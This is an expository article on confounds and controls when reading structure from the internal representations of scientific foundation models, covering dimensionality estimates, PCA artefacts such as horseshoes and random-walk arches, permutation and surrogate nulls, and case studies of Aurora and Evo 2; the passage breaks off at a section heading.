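# Interpreting learned representations in scientific foundation models: confounds and controls

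## What a learned representation is, and how structure is read from it

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network pre-trained on a broad body of scientific data and then reused for many tasks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists such models for proteins, molecules, materials, genomes, weather and the wider Earth system. During training, the network typically receives part of an observation and predicts the rest, such as the hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Researchers who examine the network's internal activations often report finding structure that nobody supplied, such as an evolutionary tree or a law of motion. However, much of this structure could also come from the method of analysis, from data that vary in only a few ways, or from a simple property such as the length of a protein.

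Evo 2, a DNA model, learned from 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life and can process a million base pairs at once (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). In chemistry, the UMA models predict the behaviour of atoms. *UniFFBench* (2025), a benchmark of such models, puts UMA's training set at half a billion atomic structures, and *UMA* (2025) reports results on materials, catalysts, molecules and molecular crystals. The weather model Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of Earth system data (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). In *AION-1* (2025), Parker, Lanusse and colleagues trained astronomy models of up to 3.1 billion parameters on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five sky surveys.

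### From an input to a matrix

Each layer of such a network turns an input into a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation or embedding. The vector's length, d, is the width of the model. In the protein model family ESM-2, every amino acid gets its own vector at every layer. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged these vectors along the chain to get one per protein. Stacking the vectors of n inputs as rows gives an n-by-d matrix. For their 25,299 proteins and a model of width 2,560, the matrix has about 65 million numbers. The maps, trees and scores that people publish about a model start from a matrix like this.

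Two choices made before computing the matrix affect the result. The first is which layer to use. Valeriani and colleagues found that middle layers grouped distantly related proteins best, while many studies use the last layer. The second is to average the vectors along the chain, which discards how they change from one position to the next. In *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) kept the whole chain as a curve. In late layers, they measured far fewer effective dimensions among the shapes of these curves than ordinary analysis gives for the flattened vectors from the same models.

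### How many directions the data use

Subtract from each column of the matrix its mean and compute the d-by-d covariance matrix, which records how each pair of columns varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of representations, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along one of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by eigenvalue. The participation ratio (PR) condenses the eigenvalues into one number, an effective dimensionality:

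PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is 100 and the sum of their squares is 66, so the ratio is about 1.5. It is this low because the data occupy three directions but vary mostly along one. Three equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of exactly 3.

The participation ratio comes out too low when it is computed from a sample. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derived the size of this bias in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Under mild symmetry assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured value is on average about 1/n plus the reciprocal of the true value, where n is the number of inputs. (Recording only some of the neurons, as in a brain, adds a further term, but in an artificial network all of them can be read.) For d equal directions, the estimate is therefore about nd/(n +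 d). With 1,000 directions, 100 inputs give an estimate of about 91, which mostly reflects the sample size, and 10,000 inputs give about 909. With only 10 directions, 100 inputs already give 9.1, so the error matters when the inputs do not far outnumber the directions.

Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio, because it adds roughly the same variance to every direction and so evens out the eigenvalues. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, deals with both errors by splitting the data into two halves and computing the covariance between them, since the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. Chun and colleagues correct the sampling error by leaving out the terms in which an input is multiplied by itself.

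The participation ratio is a linear measure, so it can mislead on curved data. Points on a circle vary equally along two directions, which gives a participation ratio of 2, but their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point locally, is 1 because the angle is enough. Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from distances between neighbours. The TwoNN method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. This quotient is usually close to 1 when the dimension is high and often much larger when it is low, so the method estimates the dimension from the distribution of quotients over all points. The Levina–Bickel estimator extends the idea to k neighbours. The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat cloud with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 has intrinsic dimension 3 and participation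 ratio 1.5.

The measured number of dimensions in use is usually small compared with the width of the model. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) studied AlphaEarth, a Google model that condenses satellite data about a place into 64 numbers. *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (Hakim, Roy and Rahman, 2025) studied protein models using IsoScore, a covariance-based score that converts into a number of dimensions in use.

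| Model | Width | Measure | Dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, three sizes | 480 to 2,560 | TwoNN, middle layers | 5 to 7 | Valeriani and colleagues |
| ProtBERT | 1,024 | IsoScore | 3 | Hakim and colleagues |
| ProtBERT-BFD | 1,024 | IsoScore | 6 | Hakim and colleagues |
| ProtXLNet | 1,024 | IsoScore | 3 | Hakim and colleagues |
| ProteinBERT | 512 | IsoScore | 120 | Hakim and colleagues |
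| AlphaEarth | 64 | Participation ratio | 13.3 | Rahman and colleagues |
| AlphaEarth | 64 | Levina–Bickel, 20 neighbours | 10.4 | Rahman and colleagues |

For AlphaEarth, the neighbour-based estimate of dimension is 10.4 and the participation ratio is 13.3. Rahman and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the data lie on a curved surface. The inference is sound in principle, because a flat cloud has at least as many dimensions as its participation ratio. But neighbour-based estimates tend to be too low when the data have more than a handful of dimensions, and that could account for part of the gap.

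Three of the four protein models are strongly anisotropic, meaning that their vectors spread mainly along a few directions. Hakim and colleagues attribute ProteinBERT's lack of strong anisotropy to its architecture and its training on annotations of gene function as well as on sequences. Another possible explanation is that ProteinBERT produces its protein vector directly, while the others average over amino acids. Four models are too few to tell these explanations apart, but averaging cannot fully explain the anisotropy, because the vectors of single amino acids in the other three models also use only about 14 dimensions.

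Low dimensionality can come from the data rather than the model. In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension of the middle layers stays between 5 and 7 although the width grows fivefold, and Valeriani and colleagues point out that earlier work found 6 to 12 dimensions in protein sequences themselves, without using a network. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that intrinsic dimension in chemistry models depended more on the data than on the network. Models of very different designs gave values of about 5 for one set of small molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials.

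A single direction can also account for most of the variance in a model's representations. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that the first principal component of the protein model ESMC-600M held 73.1% of the variance. That share alone limits the participation ratio to between about 1.6 and 1.9. The component had a rank correlation of 0.96 with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts hidden amino acids. The 73.1% is partly due to pooling natural proteins with shuffled and random sequences, which sit at the far end of the axis. Still, the same direction was the first principal component when the team analyzed each natural group alone. Any property that correlates with how easy a protein is to predict will therefore show up in this model's representations, whether or not the model has learned anything specific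 about that property.

### Five ways of reading structure

The quickest way to examine the matrix is to plot it. A PCA map plots each input by its first two components and drops the others. For AlphaEarth, those two hold 17.6% and 11.5% of the variance, so the map leaves out about 70% of it. UMAP instead links each input to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones lie close together, which preserves neighbourhoods better than the gaps between clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models of structure that a map can hide. An earlier team had described two clusters in a PCA map of metaphors about time written by many models. In new data on twelve topics, two components held only 25% to 41% of the variance, and one clustering method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic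 when it was given more dimensions. A projection can also add shapes that aren't in the data, as when PCA turns a plain random walk into smooth waves.

Researchers can also compute the Euclidean distance or cosine similarity between rows and derive neighbours, clusters or a tree, which avoids the information lost in a two-dimensional plot. However, these distances may not reflect biological similarity. Hakim and colleagues compared 6.4 million pairs of proteins and found a correlation of 0.01 between ProtBERT's cosine similarity and the score of a standard sequence alignment. Nearly all random pairs are unrelated, so this correlation is little guide to close relatives, which did lie near each other. But unrelated proteins could lie near or far, so a short distance on its own is weak evidence that two proteins are related.

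A probe is a small predictor, often a linear regression, that researchers fit to frozen representations to test whether a property can be read from them. Linear probes on AlphaEarth's vectors explained 84% of the variance in precipitation and 98% in elevation. Parker and colleagues evaluate AION-1 in a similar way, with simple linear heads on a frozen encoder. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe may compute much of the property itself. Success also does not guarantee that the property has one fixed direction. Rahman and colleagues fitted precipitation probes to small neighbourhoods and to the whole contiguous United States, and the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.14, compared with 0.10 for random directions.

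Similarity scores compare two matrices that represent the same inputs in the same order, taken from two models or from two layers of one model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall patterns of similarity among the inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, but its expected value for unrelated representations depends on the sample. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. If seven of a protein's ten nearest neighbours in one layer are also among its ten nearest in the next, that protein's overlap is 0.7. Between successive layers of ESM-2, Valeriani and colleagues measured an overlap of about 0.5 early in the network and more than 0.9 in the middle of the larger models. The overlap expected by chance for n inputs is k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for ten neighbours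 and 1,001 inputs.

The remaining method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A researcher then tries to name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Bigot and colleagues cite studies that found features for binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains in protein models. Interpretability work on Evo 2 found representations associated with viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and with the boundaries between exons (the coding stretches of genes) and introns (the non-coding stretches). When thousands of features are compared with a long list of annotations, some will match by chance.

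### Confounds, artefacts and controls

A confound is a variable related to both the representation and the property of interest, so it could explain why the two are associated. Parker and colleagues warn that confounds can arise because brightness limits and the matching of objects between surveys determine which galaxies are in AION-1's data. An artefact is a pattern created by the procedure, such as the waves in PCA or the 91 dimensions above. A control is a comparison whose outcome should differ depending on whether the claim or the rival explanation is true.

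Given one protein from a human virus and one cellular protein, a linear probe on the larger ESM models ranked them correctly at least 97% of the time. But the probe might have relied on differences in length or amino-acid composition, or on the models' known tendency to predict viral proteins badly. Bigot and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers on length, amino-acid frequencies and the frequencies of adjacent pairs, and also tested perplexity as a classifier. The probe outperformed all of them. They also kept similar sequences together when splitting the data, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising a near copy. They did not report a classifier that combined all the simple features, which would be a stronger baseline.

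Bigot and colleagues also tested whether viral proteins are hard to predict only because the model has not seen them before. Median perplexity was 5.3 for 1,723 cellular proteins that appeared in the database after the model's release, compared with 3.2 for older cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. The novelty of individual sequences therefore explains little of the gap. Whole families of viral proteins may still be rare in the training data, and this test can't rule out that explanation because new cellular proteins usually have relatives there. Bigot and colleagues think this imbalance does contribute.

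### The permutation test and the choice of null

A null model is artificial data, or a procedure for making it, that keeps specified features of the real data and destroys the structure in question. For example, each of Bigot and colleagues' shuffled proteins has the length and amino-acid composition of a real protein, but its amino acids are in random order. The most common null model in this field leaves the representations unchanged and shuffles the labels among the inputs.

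A permutation test repeats the shuffle K times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (K + 1)

Suppose distances between embeddings correlate at 0.31 with distances on an evolutionary tree, and 12 of 999 random shuffles of the species names produce a correlation of 0.31 or more. Then p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. If no shuffle had reached 0.31, p would be 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles.

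The added 1 stands for the real arrangement, which is one of the possible orderings under the null hypothesis; *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, imagine a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a real statistic more extreme than all 1,000 permuted ones. Without the added 1, these genes get a p-value of exactly zero and stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. Adding it raises their p-value to 1/1,001, which is unremarkable among 30,000 tests.

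The test also assumes that the observations are independent under the null hypothesis, but scientific data often violate this assumption. For example, related species resemble each other, and so do neighbouring places. Unrestricted shuffling breaks up these resemblances along with the association under test, so the statistics computed from shuffled data cluster too tightly around zero and the real one looks more surprising than it is.

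A null tests whether the structure it keeps is enough to explain a result without the structure it destroys. For example, a probe might identify enzymes from protein embeddings in a collection where the enzymes happen to be long. Shuffling the labels across all proteins destroys every link between label and embedding, including the one through length, so a tiny p-value shows only that some link exists. Shuffling only among proteins of similar length keeps the link through length. If the probe's real accuracy then falls in the middle of the accuracies obtained with shuffled labels, length is enough to explain it. Both tests are correct, but only the second bears on whether the model represents anything about enzymes beyond their length.

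*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of the most consequential decisions in its study of gene regulation. It uses a series of increasingly strict nulls. The weakest shuffles each embedding feature separately across genes, which leaves no geometry. One of the strictest shuffles regulatory links only among pairs of genes with similar coexpression and similar numbers of connections, so a result must exceed what coexpression alone would give.

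Time series need different nulls. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four ways of generating surrogate signals for brain recordings, including random shuffling and circular shifting. Shuffling destroys a signal's smoothness, while circular shifting largely preserves it but breaks the signal's alignment with the brain response. The paper concludes that these procedures test different hypotheses and no method is best for every purpose. Controls for experiments that intervene in a network also test different hypotheses. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether pushing activations along a fitted direction changes a model's output. Random directions with the covariance of real activations test whether any typical direction would work as well, and directions fitted to shuffled labels test whether the fitting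 procedure alone produces the effect.

The dispute over language models' metaphors shows how much the choice of comparison pairs can matter. The original team counted two responses as alike when their cosine similarity was high, and used answers to unrelated prompts for comparison. Such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11, so almost any other pair looks alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. Part of the effect remained, since ordinary pairs of answers to one prompt passed the threshold two to three times as often.

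## Waves, curves and clusters that the projection itself produces

Starting in 1978, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues ran PCA on gene frequencies from many human populations and mapped each component, shading each place by its score. The maps showed smooth gradients and waves across whole continents, which the team interpreted as traces of particular migrations, such as the spread of early farmers into Europe. According to *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, the team expected the method to give new insight into population history, but later could not interpret their results for Africa, where the genetic and archaeological record was less detailed. This suggests that much of their interpretation of the European maps came from archaeology rather than the maps themselves.

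In 2008 John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that the same patterns appear without any migration event. According to *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, they found that similar gradients can arise under "isolation by distance", a steady state in which people mostly have children with partners from nearby, so genetic similarity decreases with distance.

The reason is mathematical. The scores of the places on each component are, up to scale, the eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between places. Suppose that the places lie at equal intervals along a line and that the similarity of two places depends only on the gap h between them, as c(h). Multiply this matrix by a wave, cos(ωx). Away from the ends of the line, the result at position x is

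Σ c(h) cos(ω(x + h)) = cos(ωx) · Σ c(h) cos(ωh)

where the sums run over all gaps h, positive and negative. The sine terms cancel because c(h) equals c(−h). The wave comes back unchanged except for a constant factor, so it is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. If similarity fades gradually, this factor is largest for the longest waves, because positive and negative terms cancel when the wave is short. The first component is therefore roughly half a wave, which on a map looks like a gradient from one end to the other, and later components fit in more half-waves. On a two-dimensional map, the first two are typically gradients at right angles, followed by saddles and mounds. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, demonstrated the same link between principal components and waves for physical systems on a grid whose statistics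 are the same at every position.

The migrations may still have happened, but later simulations of farmers expanding across Europe often produced gradients perpendicular to the direction of expansion. The cause is "allele surfing", in which gene variants that happen to be common at the advancing front become common in the land it reaches. A gradient on such a map could therefore come from a migration along it, a migration across it or no migration at all.

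### Horseshoes from a single ordering

When the data points have a natural order, plotting the second component against the first often gives an arch, or "horseshoe". Archaeologists and ecologists have seen this shape for decades, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) computed how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed across 669 roll-call votes from 2005. They treated these rates as distances but trusted only the short ones, so they converted each distance to 1 − exp(−distance), which compresses the long ones. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places points so as to reproduce a table of distances, and the members fell on two horseshoes, one for each party.

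Diaconis and colleagues model a party with only one variable, each member's position on a line from left to right. Members are equally spaced, and each bill has a cut-point on the line that divides the ayes from the noes. Two members disagree on a bill exactly when its cut-point falls between them, so over many bills their rate of disagreement approaches their distance on the line. For a member at position x between 0 and 1, Diaconis and colleagues found that the first component is approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)), which rises along almost the whole line. The second is approximately cos(6.39(x − ½)), which peaks in the middle and so separates moderates from both extremes. It does not contain a second political variable, because a member's position on the line already determines it.

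The ordering is informative, since it mostly agreed with the ratings that the advocacy group Americans for Democratic Action gives members for how liberal their votes are. Among the exceptions were two sets of relatively liberal Republicans, who ended up far apart because they had taken the liberal side on different bills. For similarity matrices of this type, the first eigenvector always increases steadily and the second always has a single peak, up to sign, so plotting one against the other gives an arch whatever the subject. A horseshoe is therefore reasonable evidence for one gradient, but the second axis needs evidence of its own before anyone names it.

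### A random walk in many dimensions

A sequence can produce an arch even without an underlying gradient. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step with no preferred direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a walk of n steps when the number of dimensions is much larger than n.

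Scale the steps so that their average squared length is 1. In high dimensions, independent steps are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between positions s and t is about |s − t|, the number of steps between them. (The voting model has the same property: each cut-point between two members changes one vote, so the squared distance between their voting records is proportional to their separation on the line.) Once the mean position has gone, the matrix of inner products between positions acts as the inverse of a simple matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side, apart from the corners. Multiplying that simple matrix by a wave gives

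2 cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) · cos(ωt)

so waves are once again the eigenvectors. The two ends of the walk allow only the frequencies ω = πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Inverting the factor gives the variance along component k, up to a constant:

λₖ = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n² / (π²k²)

Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the total variance, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, and the first twelve together account for about 95%.

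The position along component k at time t is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, and plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it oscillates in two perpendicular directions at once. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projected paths closely matched these curves.

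The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares, and the sum of 1/k⁴ over all k is π⁴/90, so

PR = 1 / [(36/π⁴) · (π⁴/90)] = 90/36 = 2.5

If the 10,000 directions are equally likely, the formula nd/(n + d) gives the 1,000 individual steps of the simulated walk a participation ratio of about 909. The positions reached by adding those steps up one after another have a ratio of 2.5. Someone who saw only the arch and the 2.5 would probably conclude that the process follows a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth curve or surface within the larger space, even though every step goes in a new direction.

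The result holds for any steps, Gaussian or not, that have zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they vary along many more directions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the drift dominates the first component and the others behave as before. A walk that is pulled back towards its starting point behaves like a free random walk at first, then wanders at a roughly constant distance from that point. If the pull is very strong, the positions become nearly independent and the variance spreads almost evenly across the components. The arch is therefore most likely when a recording is short compared with the time over which the positions stay correlated.

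This mistake can arise with many neural networks, because each layer adds its output to the previous layer's. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* describes plots of activations across layers that people had interpreted as two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers. A random walk produces the same picture. But one commenter warns against dismissing every such curve, because when a process does develop in stages, the turning point of the second component tends to fall at the midpoint of the development. The curve can therefore be informative even though it is mathematically expected.

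### Phantom oscillations

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) examines signals that are smooth, or that have the same shape but are shifted slightly in time. PCA turns such signals into oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates, as Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifts in time. Suppose that every neuron in a population responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), and neuron i has strength aᵢ. The population's activity then has just one dimension. Now shift each neuron's response by a small time τᵢ, as can happen when the recordings come from different sessions. To first order, neuron i's response becomes

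aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

The extra term adds a second dimension, whose time course z′(t) is the slope of the bell, first positive and then negative. The next term in the expansion adds the curvature, which changes sign twice, so a single bump now appears as several waves. The paper analyzes a working-memory experiment in which the second and third components look like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and concludes that they are probably artefacts. The same could happen in a DNA model if many channels respond to the same feature at positions a few letters apart.

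More specialised methods can also produce patterns that are not in the data. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations, has found rotations in data that contain none. This is a reason to be careful about the loops researchers have reported among genes in single-cell models.

### The dispute over UMAP and t-SNE

PCA gives every point its true coordinates along the directions it keeps, but UMAP and t-SNE, the usual methods for drawing maps of single cells, don't guarantee this. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours and arranges the points to match those probabilities. Its perplexity setting controls roughly how many neighbours count. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a 2019 tutorial, warns that t-SNE can show very different numbers of clusters at different perplexities, and recommends UMAP for exploring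 data when there is no particular biological question.

Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes serious distortion, and that the resulting maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. Geometry supports their claim about distortion. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, so a two-dimensional map can't show ten equally dissimilar cell types to scale.

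Chari and Pachter argue that these maps are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that Chari and Pachter used the wrong tests, and propose testing whether a map preserves neighbourhoods and classes. The nearest-neighbour overlap between the full space and the map can measure the first, and how well a cell's neighbours on the map predict its type can measure the second. Lause and colleagues find that, by such measures, the maps do carry biological information.

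A map can do well on these tests and still distort distances. If two well-separated clusters are moved ten times further apart, every cell keeps its neighbours and its class, but the gap is wrong by a factor of ten. Lause and colleagues accept that UMAP and t-SNE do not preserve distances in the original space, so the disagreement is mostly about what people use the maps for. Their defence covers the inference that cells in a tight group are probably similar, but not inferences from the size of a gap, the area of a cluster or a path that seems to join two clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports that maps can exaggerate differences between clusters, lose variation in density and suggest trajectories that do not exist. The same limits apply to a UMAP of bacterial species made from Evo 2's embeddings.

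Neither kind of test shows where a separation comes from. If a map of a foundation model's embeddings separates cell types cleanly, the separation might already exist in the gene-expression measurements that the model received. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compares simple pipelines, which start from normalised gene expression, with one type of linear classifier trained on embeddings from several foundation models. One pipeline, for classifying human cells, reduced 22,000 genes to 220 principal components. The simple pipelines matched or came close to the best published results on several benchmarks, and they outperformed the foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. Separated cell types are therefore poor evidence that the embeddings contain anything new, although they may.

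### Seasons inside a weather model

Weather changes smoothly from day to day and has a strong annual cycle, so a study of a weather model needs the same comparison with the model's inputs. In *Does Aurora encode atmospheric structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) examined a small version of Aurora as it processed 2005 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They took the activations for the United States from the most compressed part of the network and computed each channel's mean, standard deviation and root mean square across the region. They joined these numbers into one vector per time point, standardised them and applied PCA.

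The first component held 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer, while spring and autumn overlapped. Resampling the data 1,000 times barely changed this component, and the resampled versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. Stormy days did not form a distinct cluster. Kasteleyn and Lucic conclude that the seasonal cycle is the main organising principle of Aurora's latent space and suggest that the model does more than simple pattern matching.

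A random walk alone would not explain the seasonal axis, because a random walk through the calendar year would put January and December, both winter months, at opposite ends of the first component. But Aurora may have contributed little to the axis. Temperatures over the United States differ so much between January and July that PCA of the weather data itself would very probably have a seasonal first component. Aurora also receives the time as an input, encoded as a set of waves, so information about the season can reach its activations without any analysis of the weather. The resampling test cannot rule out either source, because an axis inherited from the inputs would be just as stable.

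Kasteleyn and Lucic did not run PCA on the raw inputs, test an untrained network or use surrogate data. To check the raw inputs, one could pool temperature, wind and pressure over the same region in the same way, then compare how much of the variance season explains in the inputs and in the activations. If it explained 40% in the inputs and 20% in the activations, Aurora would have reduced the role of season, even though season still dominated the plot. An untrained copy of Aurora would show how much of the seasonal pattern remains after a pass through random weights. One could also give the trained model January weather with a July date. If the points moved towards summer, the date would be at least partly responsible for the axis.

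Surrogates with the same autocorrelation would test a different possibility, that a slow fluctuation with no fixed link to the calendar happened to line up with the seasons. This could happen fairly easily in one year of data, which contains only one annual cycle. More years would make the test much stronger, because a seasonal signal has to return to about the same place on the same date each year. ERA5 goes back to 1940, so those years are available.

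The finding about storms is weak for other reasons. The study had only 17 stormy days and 30 calm ones, and averaging over the whole country dilutes a storm that covers a small part of it. PCA can also miss a low-variance property that a probe would easily detect. Kasteleyn and Lucic projected the days onto the difference between the average stormy day and the average calm day, which partly separated the two groups. But with so few days and so many channels, this projection can partly separate even randomly labelled groups. A permutation test on the labels would show how much separation to expect by chance.

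### Surrogates that keep the smoothness

A null model for waves and arches has to preserve the smoothness that could produce them, and shuffling the time points destroys it. For brain recordings, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed surrogate datasets that match the means and the covariances across times, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. They used these datasets to test published findings about the prefrontal and motor cortex.

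For representations in time order, with one row per time point, a simpler recipe is phase randomisation:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to each column, which gives an amplitude and a phase for every frequency.
2. Add a random angle to the phase at each frequency, using the same angle for all columns.
3. Transform back to get a surrogate matrix.
4. Compute the statistic of interest on the surrogate, repeat the procedure many times and calculate the p-value as in a permutation test.

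The unchanged amplitudes preserve each column's autocorrelation, and the shared angles preserve the covariances between columns. The procedure changes the timing of events and destroys structure that covariances do not describe, such as sudden jumps between states.

A surrogate cannot be used to test a property that it preserves. These surrogates have exactly the same covariance matrix as the real data, and so the same eigenvalues and participation ratio. They can be used to test alignment, for example whether a component follows the calendar. To test the eigenvalues, one can draw separate random angles for each column, which keeps the columns smooth but breaks the relations between them.

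Phase randomisation also assumes that the series fluctuates around a steady level. If the series starts and ends in different places, the surrogates are misleading, because they always wrap around to where they began. For a long random walk in high dimensions, the first component has 61% of the variance, compared with about 30% for surrogates with separate angles, so the walk would wrongly appear to have extra structure. A better null here is to shuffle the order of the steps and add them up again, which gives another walk with the same steps and end point.

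Spatial data need equivalent controls. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combined PCA with kriging, which models how similarity changes with distance, to correct genetic maps for the periodic shapes described above. In brain imaging, *Neurophysiological signatures of cortical micro-architecture* compared a leading component with other brain maps and tested the correlations against null maps with the same spatial autocorrelation.

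### Parallel analysis

Even unrelated columns of random numbers produce a first component that is larger than the second, because PCA sorts the eigenvalues. Parallel analysis estimates how large each one would be by chance:

1. Run PCA on the real matrix and list the eigenvalues from largest to smallest.
2. Shuffle each column separately, which keeps its values but removes its relation to the other columns, and run PCA again.
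3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find, say, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep the leading components of the real data up to the first one that fails to exceed its percentile.

*Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of a model of coupled neurons, used a similar test with 10,000 permutations to judge how much variance its components explained. In *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, Patterson, Price and Reich (2006) used statistical theory to derive formal significance tests for genetic data. They also found that, with a given amount of data, two populations are practically impossible to tell apart if they differ by less than a threshold amount, but easy to tell apart if they differ by slightly more. A component that fails the test may therefore reflect a real difference that is too small for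 the dataset.

A component that passes may still have a trivial cause. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a permutation test of the eigenvalues to avoid being fooled by random walks, but shuffling each column would make the problem worse. In the walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, shuffling would reduce the first component's share from 61% to about 0.2%, so the unshuffled walk would pass easily. When the rows have an order in time or space, step 2 should use surrogates that keep the smoothness of each column.

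### Checking the pattern in the full space

The remaining control is to measure the claimed pattern without the projection. For a cluster, researchers can find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, count how many belong to the same group, and compare that count with the count under shuffled labels. For an arch, they can fit the representations as a smooth function of the ordering and subtract the fit. If the variable that supposedly explains the second axis no longer correlates with the residuals, a single ordering is enough to explain the arch.

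Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory geometry of transformer representations across layers*, treated the activations in successive layers of three language models as a path. They calculated every reported number from the full vectors and used projections only for display. They fitted the projection once, to the input layer, and applied it unchanged to all later layers, so that a change of axes could not make points appear to move.

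Pandey and colleagues measured the average angle between successive steps, which can distinguish these paths from a random walk. In high dimensions, a random walk turns by about 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, at each step. They found averages of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning and analogy prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes of wording. The paths are much straighter than a random walk, and no projection could have caused this. They might be straight because activations from all prompts drift in the same direction as they pass through the network. Subtracting the average path before measuring the angles would test this explanation.

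Two of their other controls are less useful for ruling out a random walk. They shuffled the order of the layers, which would disrupt any smooth path, including a random one. They also checked that PCA, UMAP and t-SNE gave consistent pictures, but all three start from the same vectors, and an arch that comes from a simple ordering could well appear in each.

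## The tree of life in the DNA model Evo 2

In August 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, reported that the DNA model Evo 2 arranges bacteria by ancestry. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (Goodfire, 2025) reports that distances between species in the model's activations closely follow their distances on the evolutionary tree. Biologists have reconstructed that tree without Evo 2, so the claim can be checked against it. But related bacteria also resemble each other in simple ways, such as how often each letter occurs in their DNA, and a model could pick up these resemblances without representing ancestry.

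Goodfire took its reference tree from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which compares 120 marker genes across bacteria. The phylogenetic distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them, which is proportional to the number of mutational differences in those genes.

### From genomes to distances

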